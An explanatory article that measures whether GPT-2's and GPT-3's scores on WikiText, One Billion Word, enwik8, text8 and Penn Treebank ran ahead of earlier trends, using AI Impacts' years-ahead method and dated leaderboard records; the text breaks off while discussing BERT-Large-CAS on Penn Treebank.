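# Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke prior trends on language modeling benchmarks

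## What was measured and what counts as a break in trend

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both set records on established tests of text prediction, although OpenAI had not trained either of them for those tests. AI forecasters have since disagreed about how surprising the records should have been. Some regard GPT-3 as a jump, while others regard it as the continuation of a trend that already included GPT-2. Much of the disagreement results from their choices of what to plot and what to plot it against.

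GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages reached through links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its parameters for every prediction. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design nearly unchanged and trained the larger model on 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words), mostly from web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. Both teams also trained smaller models, the smallest with 117 million parameters for GPT-2 and 125 million for GPT-3.

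### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

To score a language model, a tester takes text from outside its training data and runs the model along it. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester keeps only the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

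where $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss: $e^L$ if the logarithms are natural ones, $2^L$ if they are base-2 logarithms and the loss is in bits. Bits per character is the total number of bits divided by the number of characters in the text.

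If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the negative base-2 logarithms of these are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 8 bits. The loss is 2 bits per word and the perplexity is 4, which means the text was as hard to predict as if each word had been picked at random from four equally likely words. If the text is 20 characters long, including spaces, the loss is 0.4 bits per character.

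Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* compares the perplexity of three simple models on 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal. The perplexity is 962 for a model that uses only the overall frequency of each word, 170 for one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the two preceding words.

Perplexities are comparable only when they are calculated over the same units. A model that predicts single characters has far fewer options at each step than one that predicts whole words, so its perplexity is much lower, but that doesn't show which model is better. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* estimates that, for a dataset where words average 5.6 characters, perplexity per word is roughly 2 raised to the power of 5.6 times the bits per character, so one bit per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 49 per word.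 GPT-2 predicts word parts, while most of the benchmarks are scored per word. Radford and colleagues therefore added up the log probability of the whole test text and divided it by the number of units as the benchmark counts them, which puts the score on the benchmark's scale.

### The five benchmarks

Each benchmark has a training text and a separate test text of the same kind. The benchmarks differ greatly in size and in how badly preprocessing distorted the original English.

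Penn Treebank is a small, old dataset with about 929,000 words of newspaper text for training and 82,000 for testing. The usual version dates from 2010, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed the punctuation, replaced every number with N and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. They replaced the rest, nearly one token in twenty, with a placeholder.

Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, thought this too unrealistic and built WikiText from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". It keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and its articles are whole, so a model can use information from many sentences earlier. WikiText-103 has 28,475 training articles with 103 million tokens, and WikiText-2 has 600 with about 2 million. Both use the same 60 test articles, but WikiText-2 has a smaller vocabulary,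 so placeholders replace more of the words.

The One Billion Word benchmark contains about 0.8 billion words of news, with a vocabulary of almost 800,000 words. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, removed duplicate sentences and put the rest in random order, so the benchmark only tests prediction within a sentence. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, traced the text to a 2011 news collection and found that models trained on more recent data do worse on it, so they consider it a poor test of general language modeling.

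LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from an unpublished novel. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) kept a passage if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and nobody guessed it from the final sentence alone. About one candidate in 25 met both conditions, leaving 10,022 passages of roughly 75 tokens each. Researchers report either accuracy (how often the model's top choice is right) or the perplexity on that last word. None of the models Paperno and colleagues tried got more than 1% right.

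### Zero-shot scores and in-domain records

Before GPT-2, teams usually competed on these benchmarks through in-domain training, which meant training a model on the benchmark's own training text and then running it on the test text. For LAMBADA, Paperno and colleagues supplied 2,662 further novels as training text. GPT-2's results are zero-shot, which OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains as using the benchmark's data only for a final test. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues use "zero-shot" for prompts with no worked examples of the task and "few-shot" for prompts with as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot testing doesn't change the model's parameters. It suits LAMBADA, where completed passages can serve as examples. Penn Treebank is running text with no obvious division into examples, so Brown and colleagues reported only a zero-shot score for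 it.

A table of in-domain records compares models trained on the same text, so a better score is fairly good evidence of a better method. Putting a zero-shot score at the top of such a table is odd, because that model was trained on none of the benchmark's training text and on an enormous amount of other text.

A model does worse on a benchmark if it hasn't trained on that benchmark's own training data. Benchmarks have conventions that are rare elsewhere. For example, the placeholder for rare words is very common in Penn Treebank's training data but appears only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. Differences in subject matter and style also hurt performance. Jurafsky and Martin show that simple models trained on Shakespeare are almost useless for predicting the Wall Street Journal.

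However, GPT-2's training set, WebText, is several thousand times the size of Penn Treebank's. The two WikiText benchmarks suggest how much this matters, because they share the same test articles but WikiText-103 has far more training text. Before GPT-2, the record perplexity was about 39 on WikiText-2 and about 18 on WikiText-103. WikiText-2's smaller vocabulary should, if anything, make it easier, so its shortage of training text is probably the main reason for the gap. GPT-2, which used neither training set, had scores less than one point apart on the two. Likewise, Radford and colleagues found large improvements on the small benchmarks, while GPT-2 fell well short of the record on One Billion Word, the largest.

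So a leap on Penn Treebank or WikiText-2 comes partly from lifting a limit on data that earlier entrants had mostly accepted. The source of the training text matters a lot for judging whether the methods suddenly got better, but not for forecasting the best published score.

### Measuring the size of a break

The most developed method for sizing a break comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology in order to judge how likely they are in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses a jump as the number of years by which a record came early:

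$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so 190 units are unexpected, which equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the expected progress means that catching up after a delay doesn't count as a break. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the result is zero.

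AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain breaks. It measures a break by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the new point is, and calls a break of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large. It calls a break "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. Twenty of the trends had at least one break of ten years or more. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years' contest results, whether the researchers used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

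Ten years is a demanding threshold for benchmarks this young. WikiText appeared in 2016. According to The Gradient, the record perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 40.8 to 16.4 in less than two years, or more than 12 points a year. At that rate, a score ten years ahead of trend would be below zero, and perplexity cannot go below 1. We learn very little from a finding of "no moderate break" on such a benchmark, so smaller leads should also be stated in years.

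The yearly rate in the formula is the average between the first and last points of an earlier period chosen by the researcher. Under AI Impacts' rules of thumb, researchers assume a straight line unless the curve bends upward, lean towards an exponential in doubtful cases, and accept a new, faster trend only from the third point onward. The choice of trend can still decide the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years on a hyperbola, a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better.

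The same thing happens with perplexity. Suppose the record on a benchmark was 160 in 2010, 80 in 2014 and 70 in 2018, and a new model scores 40 in 2019.

| Baseline period | Years ahead, plotting perplexity | Years ahead, plotting its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 11 | 15.8 |

The top left figure comes from a fall of 90 points in eight years, or 11.25 points a year. At that pace, the last 30 points would have taken 2.7 years. They took one, so the model is about 1.7 years ahead of the trend. If the baseline starts in 2014, the pace is only 2.5 points a year and the same model is 11 years ahead, which is a moderate break. Most of the difference comes from the slow progress in the years just before the new score.

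Taking logarithms raises both figures, because a fall from 80 to 40 then counts as much as a fall from 160 to 80. The two scales can differ widely. When Chelba and colleagues combined several models, perplexity fell from 67.6 to 43.8, which is a 35% cut in perplexity but a 10% cut in bits. The logarithm is the better measure in principle, because it is the loss that training minimizes. But many papers print only perplexities, and readers tend to judge jumps by the numbers they see.

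A third influence is whether another team published a result in between, since the formula measures each jump from the last published record. Suppose that, in the invented case, a rival reached 55 in the middle of 2018. With the 2014 baseline and plain perplexity, the rival is 5.5 years ahead of trend, and the model that scores 40 half a year later is only 2.2 years ahead. Neither jump counts as a moderate break, although the final score and its date are the same as before.

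### Time, compute and the size of the budget

All of this measures progress by the calendar. Language models also improve when developers spend more training compute on them, that is, more arithmetic operations during training. Three questions therefore need separate answers:

- Was the score ahead of the trend over time?
- Was it ahead of the trend in training compute, meaning better than one would expect from a model with that much compute?
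- Did training compute itself jump ahead of its own trend?

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the compute used for record models grows tenfold every two years, and each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount. One developer then uses a hundred times the compute of the previous record, set a year earlier. That increase would normally take four years, so both the score and the compute are three years ahead of their trends over time, but the score is exactly on trend for its compute. If another developer reaches the same loss that year with the usual amount of compute for that year, thanks to a better design, the score is still three years ahead over time and is also well ahead of the trend for its compute.

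Under the AI Impacts method, a break in trend counts even if a jump in spending caused it. Nuclear weapons count, although Grace points out that they followed a project costing around 23 billion dollars in 2018 money, presumably a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives. Similarly, a sudden increase in the training budget can produce a break in the trend over time, even if anyone who knew the budget could have predicted the score using a scaling law (a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute).

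Parameter counts are a poor substitute for compute here, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. Brown and colleagues list the largest language models before GPT-3 at 1.5, 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, which makes GPT-3's 175 billion look like a leap. But they also estimate that a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters needed roughly the same training compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million.

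## Records on WikiText and One Billion Word

In February 2019, GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103, five weeks after another model had set the record at 18.3. An improvement of this size was not unusual for the benchmark. On WikiText-2, which uses the same test articles, GPT-2 cut the record from 39.14 to 18.34, the largest jump in that benchmark's short history.

### WikiText-103 before GPT-2

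The WikiText-103 series starts in December 2016 with *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, in which Grave, Joulin and Usunier trained an LSTM that had a perplexity of 48.7. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. They then added a cache, which stores the network's internal state at each recent position along with the word that came next. When the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word that followed it. This helps because words recur within an article. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. A cache of 2,000 words lowered the perplexity to 40.8.

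*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) took the record soon afterwards with a network that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words instead of carrying a memory. OpenCodePapers, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, lists the network's score as 37.2. The leaderboard shows no new record until March 2018, when another two recurrent networks reached 33.0 and 29.2 within a week of each other.

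The next two records came from Transformers, the type of network GPT-2 is. A Transformer uses all the earlier words in a window directly, without compressing them into a running memory. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018) describes the earliest Transformer on the leaderboard, which saved parameters by giving rare words smaller internal representations than common ones. *Transformer-XL* (2019) extended the window by passing internal states from one stretch of text to the next, and lowered the record from 20.5 to 18.3.

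| First posted | Model | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2016 | LSTM with cache | 40.8 |
| 23 December 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 37.2 |
| 22 March 2018 | Recurrent network (QRNN) | 33.0 |
| 27 March 2018 | LSTM with extra memory | 29.2 |
| 28 September 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 20.5 |
| 9 January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | 17.48 |

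The fall from 40.8 to 18.3 took 757 days, or 2.07 years. Putting the logarithms of these scores into the AI Impacts formula gives GPT-2's lead over the trend:

$$\frac{\ln(18.3/17.48)}{\ln(40.8/18.3)\,/\,2.07} - 0.10 \approx 0.02 \text{ years}$$

GPT-2's gain equaled about 43 days of progress at the earlier rate and came 36 days after Transformer-XL, so it was a week early. The choice of baseline hardly matters. GPT-2 was exactly on time if the trend starts from the plain LSTM's perplexity of 48.7, and about a week late if it starts from the 29.2 of March 2018. Using perplexities instead of their logarithms, the same baselines put it between one and two weeks late. Removing Transformer-XL from the record doesn't create a jump either, since GPT-2 would then have been 12 days early, measured from the 20.5 of September 2018.

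Leaderboard dates can be too early, because teams revise their papers and leaderboards tend to list the final score under the first posting date. The current abstract of *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* gives a perplexity of 18.7, which OpenCodePapers dates to September 2018. But the January 2019 abstract of *Transformer-XL* gives the previous record as 20.5, so the 18.7 probably came later. If the leaderboard dates were right, progress would have almost stopped in the months before GPT-2, with perplexity falling only from 18.7 to 18.3. Using just those months as the baseline would put GPT-2 half a year ahead of trend. The gated convolutional network's 37.2 may also be a revised figure, since the leaderboard also lists a 44.9 for the same model on the same day.

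GPT-2's margin of 0.82 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in its score. Radford and colleagues gained 2.5 to 5 points by cleaning up artifacts in the test texts, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the choice of tokenization has sometimes improved WikiText-103 scores too. On the other hand, GPT-2 had a handicap that the earlier record holders didn't. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and Radford and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training text. If this worsened its score by five points, GPT-2 would otherwise have scored about 12.5, which is still less than a year ahead of trend.

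The largest departure from trend before GPT-2 came in September 2018, when the first Transformer in the table lowered perplexity from 29.2 to 20.5. On a logarithmic scale, that was about ten months ahead of the trend since December 2016. GPT-2's result does not stand out from the trend in this series.

### The same articles with less training text

WikiText-2 had more entrants in the same period. Merity and colleagues set the first record, 80.8, when they introduced the benchmark in September 2016. Grave and colleagues lowered it to 68.9 with their cache. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a page that tracks published scores, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) then lowered the record to 52.0, and other teams built on its model to reach 44.3, 40.68 and finally 39.14.

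Earlier models had together halved the record in about two years, and GPT-2 more than halved it again with a score of 18.34. If the 39.14 score is dated to September 2018, GPT-2 was about 0.6 years ahead of the whole earlier trend in perplexity and 1.7 years ahead in log perplexity.

Progress had slowed before GPT-2, though. The last improvement, from a perplexity of 40.68 to 39.14, had taken about ten months. Measured against the trend over those ten months alone, GPT-2 was 11 years ahead in perplexity and 16 years ahead in log perplexity, which AI Impacts would call a moderate break. These estimates deserve little weight because they rest on one small improvement.

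Even the smallest of OpenAI's four models, with 117 million parameters, scored 29.41 on WikiText-2, almost ten points better than the old record of 39.14. On WikiText-103, it scored 37.50, slightly worse than the gated convolutional network, and only the largest of the four beat the record of 18.3. The results differ this much because the existing record was far lower on WikiText-103 than on WikiText-2.

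The main reason is the amount of training text. The cleanest evidence comes from Grave and colleagues, who trained LSTMs with the same number of units on both training sets and changed little except the settings that guard against overfitting (learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text). Perplexity was 99.3 after training on the small set and 48.7 after the large one.

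On the logarithmic scale, that difference is 0.71, so giving a 2016 network fifty times as much Wikipedia text improved its score almost as much as GPT-2 improved the WikiText-2 record (0.76). Grave and colleagues found that their plain LSTM with the larger training set easily beat more sophisticated methods restricted to the smaller one, so they urged researchers to compare methods on larger datasets.

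The benchmarks' vocabularies, about 33,000 words for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, can't explain the gap, because WikiText-2's smaller vocabulary should make prediction easier. WikiText-2 replaces rare words with a placeholder, which is nearly as common as "the". *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* counts 11,540 placeholders in the benchmark's validation text (held-out text used for tuning), against 12,481 uses of "the". A model trained on such text learns to predict the placeholder and never has to predict the rare word it replaces.

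The smallest GPT-2 model did eight points better on the WikiText-2 version of the articles, but the largest did nearly one point worse, so it's hard to say exactly how many points the vocabulary accounts for. Still, both differences are well below the 21 points that separated the two records.

Most of the WikiText-2 jump probably came from training on more text. Transformer-XL had already reached a perplexity of 18.3 on the same test articles after training on the larger WikiText-103 set, a month before GPT-2 reached 18.34. GPT-2 was new in reaching this level without training on any Wikipedia text.

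Later scores fit this explanation. NLP-progress lists two models from 2019 with scores of about 38.6 and one from 2022 with 38.0, all from the older line of recurrent networks, so the record without outside text improved by only about one point in more than three years. The small training set of 2 million words is probably not the only reason for the slow progress, since researchers had probably also lost interest in the benchmark after a general-purpose model beat the earlier scores by so much.

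### Smaller gains on enwik8 and text8, and a loss on One Billion Word

Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on two benchmarks that measure prediction per character. Enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia download, including markup, and researchers usually score it in bits per byte or per character. Text8 also comes from Wikipedia but contains only lower-case letters and spaces, with no markup. Transformer-XL had set both records in January 2019, at 0.99 bits on enwik8 and 1.08 on text8. GPT-2 scored 0.93 on enwik8 and 0.98 on text8.

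GPT-2's gains on enwik8 and text8 were both somewhat ahead of trend. The best 2016 models in the NLP-progress tables scored 1.27 on each benchmark. Measured from there, GPT-2 was four or five months early on enwik8 and about a year early on text8. Its gain on enwik8 was slightly smaller than the one Transformer-XL had made five weeks before, when the record fell from 1.06 to 0.99, but its gain on text8 was twice as large as Transformer-XL's.

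On One Billion Word, however, GPT-2 scored 42.16, far worse than the record of 21.8, which Transformer-XL also held. GPT-2 barely improved on the 43.8 that Chelba and colleagues had reached in 2013 by combining several models, so it was about five years behind the field. The next smaller version, with 762 million parameters, scored 44.6, so doubling the model's size didn't help much.

Radford and colleagues suggest two likely causes. The benchmark's training set is large, which helps models trained on it, and its sentences are shuffled, which deprives GPT-2 of the long context it had learned to use. Shuffling makes prediction harder for every model, but the models trained on the benchmark had at least learned from isolated sentences. Ngo and colleagues found that the age of the news text hurts models trained on newer data, so it may also have hurt GPT-2, which was trained on web pages linked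 up to the end of 2017.

The explanation based on dataset size is easy to check against the other benchmarks. Perplexity and bits per character are on different scales, but percentage changes in the loss can be compared because they don't depend on whether the loss is per word or per character.

| Benchmark | Training text | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 2 million words | 39.14 | 18.34 | −21% |
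| text8 | 17 million words | 1.08 bits | 0.98 bits | −9% |
| enwik8 | under 100 million bytes | 0.99 bits | 0.93 bits | −6% |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million words | 18.3 | 17.48 | −2% |
| One Billion Word | 800 million words | 21.8 | 42.16 | +21% |

GPT-2's advantage shrinks as the benchmark's own training set grows, and it becomes a large disadvantage on the benchmark with the largest training set. This is what we would expect if much of GPT-2's lead came from training on more text than its competitors. However, five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in markup, vocabulary and sentence order.

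In the best-known summary of these results, Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 set new records on 7 of the 8 language modeling datasets they tested. The eight are the five in the table plus Penn Treebank, LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test. On the last of these, in which a model picks a missing word from ten options, GPT-2 raised the record accuracy from 85.7% to 93.3% for common nouns and from 82.3% to 89.1% for names.

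The claim is accurate as a count, but it gives a 2% improvement on WikiText-103 the same weight as a 21% improvement on WikiText-2. The seven successes also aren't independent, since four are on Wikipedia text and two of those use the same 60 articles. Radford and colleagues wanted to show that one model could do well on many kinds of text without retraining, and the count is better evidence for that than for faster progress on any one benchmark.

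### WikiText-103 after GPT-2

GPT-2 held the WikiText-103 record for two months. In April 2019, another team brought Transformer-XL down to a perplexity of 16.4 with dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps learning from each passage of the test text after predicting it. This improvement also came within a few days of the date expected from the trend. In June, *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) reported 17.4 without dynamic evaluation, after some further training of Transformer-XL. This model scored slightly better than GPT-2 with a sixth as many parameters (257 million).

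A larger improvement came in September 2019, when Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* described a Transformer with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. OpenCodePapers lists the model's score as 10.81. The Megatron-LM team converted this score to the per-word scale, as Radford and colleagues had done for GPT-2.

Megatron-LM was about eight months ahead of the December 2016 to April 2019 trend on the logarithmic scale and a little over one month ahead in plain perplexity. This is well short of a moderate break, but a much clearer lead than GPT-2's. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) puts Megatron-LM's training text at 170 gigabytes, about four times the size of GPT-2's, and cautions that a collection that large might include some of the test articles.

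By this time, researchers were keeping separate records for models trained only on the benchmark's standard text and models trained on other text. The Compressive Transformer, which stores older context in compressed form, reached a perplexity of 17.1 in November 2019. Its paper described this as 1.2 points better than the previous record, counting Transformer-XL's 18.3 as the record and excluding models trained on other text, such as GPT-2. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) also claimed a record that month among models trained on the standard text. Its method searches the training text for contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into its predictions. This lowered an existing Transformer's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, and adding a cache lowered it to 15.79.

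Whether GPT-2 ever held the WikiText-103 record depends on whether models may train on text from outside the benchmark. Several competing teams didn't count GPT-2's result.

The two sets of records developed differently after 2019. Among models trained only on WikiText-103, the best score reached 14.8 in October 2021 with *GNN-LM* (2021), another method that looks up similar contexts. On the logarithmic scale, yearly progress was about a fifth of what it had been before Transformer-XL. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) calls WikiText-103 a small dataset on which models overfit severely without strong countermeasures. Its best model scored 18.25, almost the same as Transformer-XL three years earlier. Progress on WikiText-103 seems to have run into the same limit as on WikiText-2, but later and at a lower perplexity.

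Among models allowed to use outside text, Megatron-LM's perplexity of 10.81 remained the best score on the leaderboard until December 2021, when RETRO scored 2.4. RETRO looks up passages in a database of trillions of tokens, and a perplexity that low is hard to explain unless the database contained much of the test text.

GPT-3 doesn't appear in either series. Brown and colleagues reported no score for it on WikiText, enwik8, text8 or One Billion Word because these benchmarks overlapped with its training text. Penn Treebank was the only benchmark they kept that scores every word of a running text.

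## Records on Penn Treebank

On Penn Treebank, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from about 46 to 35.76, and GPT-3 reached 20.5. Compared with the pace of progress from 2014 to 2017, GPT-2 was roughly on schedule and GPT-3 was somewhere between a few months and three years early. But the record had hardly moved in the fifteen months before GPT-2, so GPT-2 looks like a large jump compared with that period.

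### The records up to 2020

*Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) quotes the early scores from Mikolov's thesis. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous four, had a perplexity of 141. A simple neural network did no better (141.8), but a recurrent one reached 124.7, or 123.2 with dynamic evaluation (learning during the test).

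The later dates and scores below come mostly from OpenCodePapers. They are for single models, not averages of several.

| First posted | Model | Perplexity | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2013 | Recurrent network* | 123.2 | Benchmark only |
| 8 September 2014 | Regularized LSTM | 78.4 | Benchmark only |
| 16 December 2015 | Variational LSTM | 75.2 | Benchmark only |
| 12 July 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | Benchmark only |
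| 5 November 2016 | Network designed by automated search | 64.0 | Benchmark only |
| 7 August 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 (52.8 with a cache) | Benchmark only |
| 21 September 2017 | AWD-LSTM* | 51.1 | Benchmark only |
| 10 November 2017 | AWD-LSTM-MoS* | 47.69 | Benchmark only |
| 21 May 2018 | AWD-LSTM-MoS, trained layer by layer* | 46.34 | Benchmark only |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.76 | Web pages |
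| 20 April 2019 | BERT-Large-CAS | 31.34 per word part | Books, Wikipedia and the benchmark |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia |

\* with dynamic evaluation

Every record holder before GPT-2 was trained only on the benchmark's own small training text. A network can easily memorize a text that short, so much of the work went into preventing overfitting. The 2014 LSTM used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and AWD-LSTM combined several such techniques. Transformer-XL, which held the WikiText-103 record when GPT-2 appeared, had a better design, but with so little text to train on, it reached a perplexity of about 54.5 on Penn Treebank, well behind the best LSTMs.

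Progress in 2017 came from both better models and dynamic evaluation. AWD-LSTM improved on earlier models, and *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) reported that dynamic evaluation lowered its score by another six points. The November record came from a model that mixes several probability distributions for the next word. It scored 54.44 without dynamic evaluation and 47.69 with it.

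OpenCodePapers misdates the 46.34 to August 2017, which would make it the record for the following year and a half. The abstract posted that month, *Gradual Learning of Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), gives a perplexity of 61.7. The 46.34 appears in the revision of 21 May 2018, *Gradual Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which Aharoni, Rattner and Permuter (2017) built on the model from November 2017, training its layers one after another and also using dynamic evaluation.

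Other researchers seem to have overlooked this score. In August 2018, *Improved Language Modeling by Decoding the Past* presented 47.3 as an improvement on the state of the art, and Radford and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a 46.54 from September 2018. By either figure, the record had improved by less than 1.5 points since November 2017.

GPT-2 then improved the record by more than ten points. But it cut the record loss by only 7%, compared with 21% on WikiText-2, even though Penn Treebank has less than half as much training text. Only the two largest of OpenAI's four models beat the Penn Treebank record. The smallest beat the WikiText-2 record but scored 65.85 on Penn Treebank, about level with the best model of mid-2016. The most likely reason for the smaller gain is Penn Treebank's heavy preprocessing, which leaves text very unlike the web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

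### How many years ahead

The regularized LSTM of September 2014 and the 47.69 of November 2017 are 3.17 years apart. Perplexity fell by 30.71 points in that time:

$$\frac{78.4-47.69}{3.17}\approx 9.68 \text{ points per year}$$

GPT-2 arrived 1.26 years after the end of this period and GPT-3 2.55 years after it. Extending the line from November 2017 gives:

$$\text{GPT-2: }\frac{47.69-35.76}{9.68}-1.26\approx -0.03 \text{ years}$$

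$$\text{GPT-3: }\frac{47.69-20.5}{9.68}-2.55\approx 0.26 \text{ years}$$

Relative to the trend line, GPT-2 was about eleven days late and GPT-3 was three months early. Someone who had drawn this line at the end of 2017 would have predicted a perplexity of 35.5 for the date of GPT-2 and 23.0 for the date of GPT-3.

The fit is partly luck, because a straight line in perplexity can't continue for long. This one passes 1, the lowest possible perplexity, in September 2022. In logarithms, the pace was 0.157 a year:

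$$\text{GPT-2: }\frac{\ln(47.69/35.76)}{0.157}-1.26\approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

$$\text{GPT-3: }\frac{\ln(47.69/20.5)}{0.157}-2.55\approx 2.8 \text{ years}$$

The logarithmic line predicts 39.1 for February 2019 and 32.0 for May 2020, so it makes GPT-3 a much clearer departure than GPT-2.

Both calculations start from November 2017 so that the delay in 2018 doesn't inflate GPT-2's lead. If they started instead from the May 2018 perplexity of 46.34 and assumed the same yearly pace, GPT-2 would be 0.4 years ahead of the trend in perplexity and 0.9 years ahead in log perplexity.

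Other baselines give very different answers:

| Baseline | GPT-2, perplexity | GPT-2, logarithm | GPT-3, perplexity | GPT-3, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2017 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Same years, no dynamic evaluation | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| November 2017 to May 2018 | 3.4 | 4.0 | – | – |
| November 2017 to the eve of GPT-2 | 9.9 | 11.4 | – | – |
| September 2014 to GPT-2 | – | – | 0.3 | 1.9 |

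The second row leaves out models that updated their parameters during the test. GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't do this, so the comparison is more even in that respect. The trend in this row runs from 78.4 to 54.44, and both models are further ahead of it than in the first row. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the underlying models had improved. The first row is the right one for the best published score by any method.

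The third and fourth rows use the slow period. The record fell by only 1.35 points between November 2017 and May 2018, then did not change until GPT-2. With those two records as the baseline, the AI Impacts formula puts GPT-2 three or four years ahead of trend. If the nine months without a record also count as part of the slow trend, GPT-2 is about ten or eleven years ahead, around the threshold for a moderate break. If the overlooked 46.34 is replaced with the 46.54 that Radford and colleagues used, the formula gives 7.6 years in perplexity and 8.8 in log perplexity.

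These large figures are sensitive to small changes in the data. Changing one LSTM's score by 0.2 points and its date by a few months is enough to double GPT-2's lead. The longer baseline deserves more weight because it includes seven records and a fall of more than 30 points, but it is also uneven, with more than half of that fall coming in the year to November 2017. The November 2017 record was itself 1.4 years ahead of the 2014 to 2016 pace in perplexity and 2.1 years ahead in log perplexity. Log perplexity fell by 0.29 in that twelve-month period, slightly more than GPT-2's gain of 0.26. GPT-3 then improved on GPT-2 by 0.56 in about fifteen months.

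The slow period does show that researchers who trained models only on the benchmark's training set were getting very small gains. The record moved again when OpenAI entered a model trained on other text. GPT-2 would have badly surprised a forecaster who expected everyone to keep to the small training set, but not one who extrapolated from the records set between 2014 and 2017.

### The score GPT-3 had to beat

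Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 set a new record on Penn Treebank by 15 points. They subtracted GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 from GPT-2's 35.8, which their table labels as the best zero-shot result. By then, a model with in-domain training had reported a lower perplexity than GPT-2's.

That model was BERT-Large-CAS, described in *Language Models with Transformers* (2019) two months after GPT-2. Wang, Li and Smola started from BERT, a Transformer trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. To make it predict the next word, they prevented it from using later words and continued training on Penn Treebank. With only a new output layer, the smaller version of BERT had a poor perplexity of 62.4. They then tried random combinations of two changes, adding LSTM layers and freezing some of BERT's existing layers, and kept the combination that did best on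 validation text. This lowered the perplexity to 34.47, and the same procedure with the larger BERT gave 31.34.

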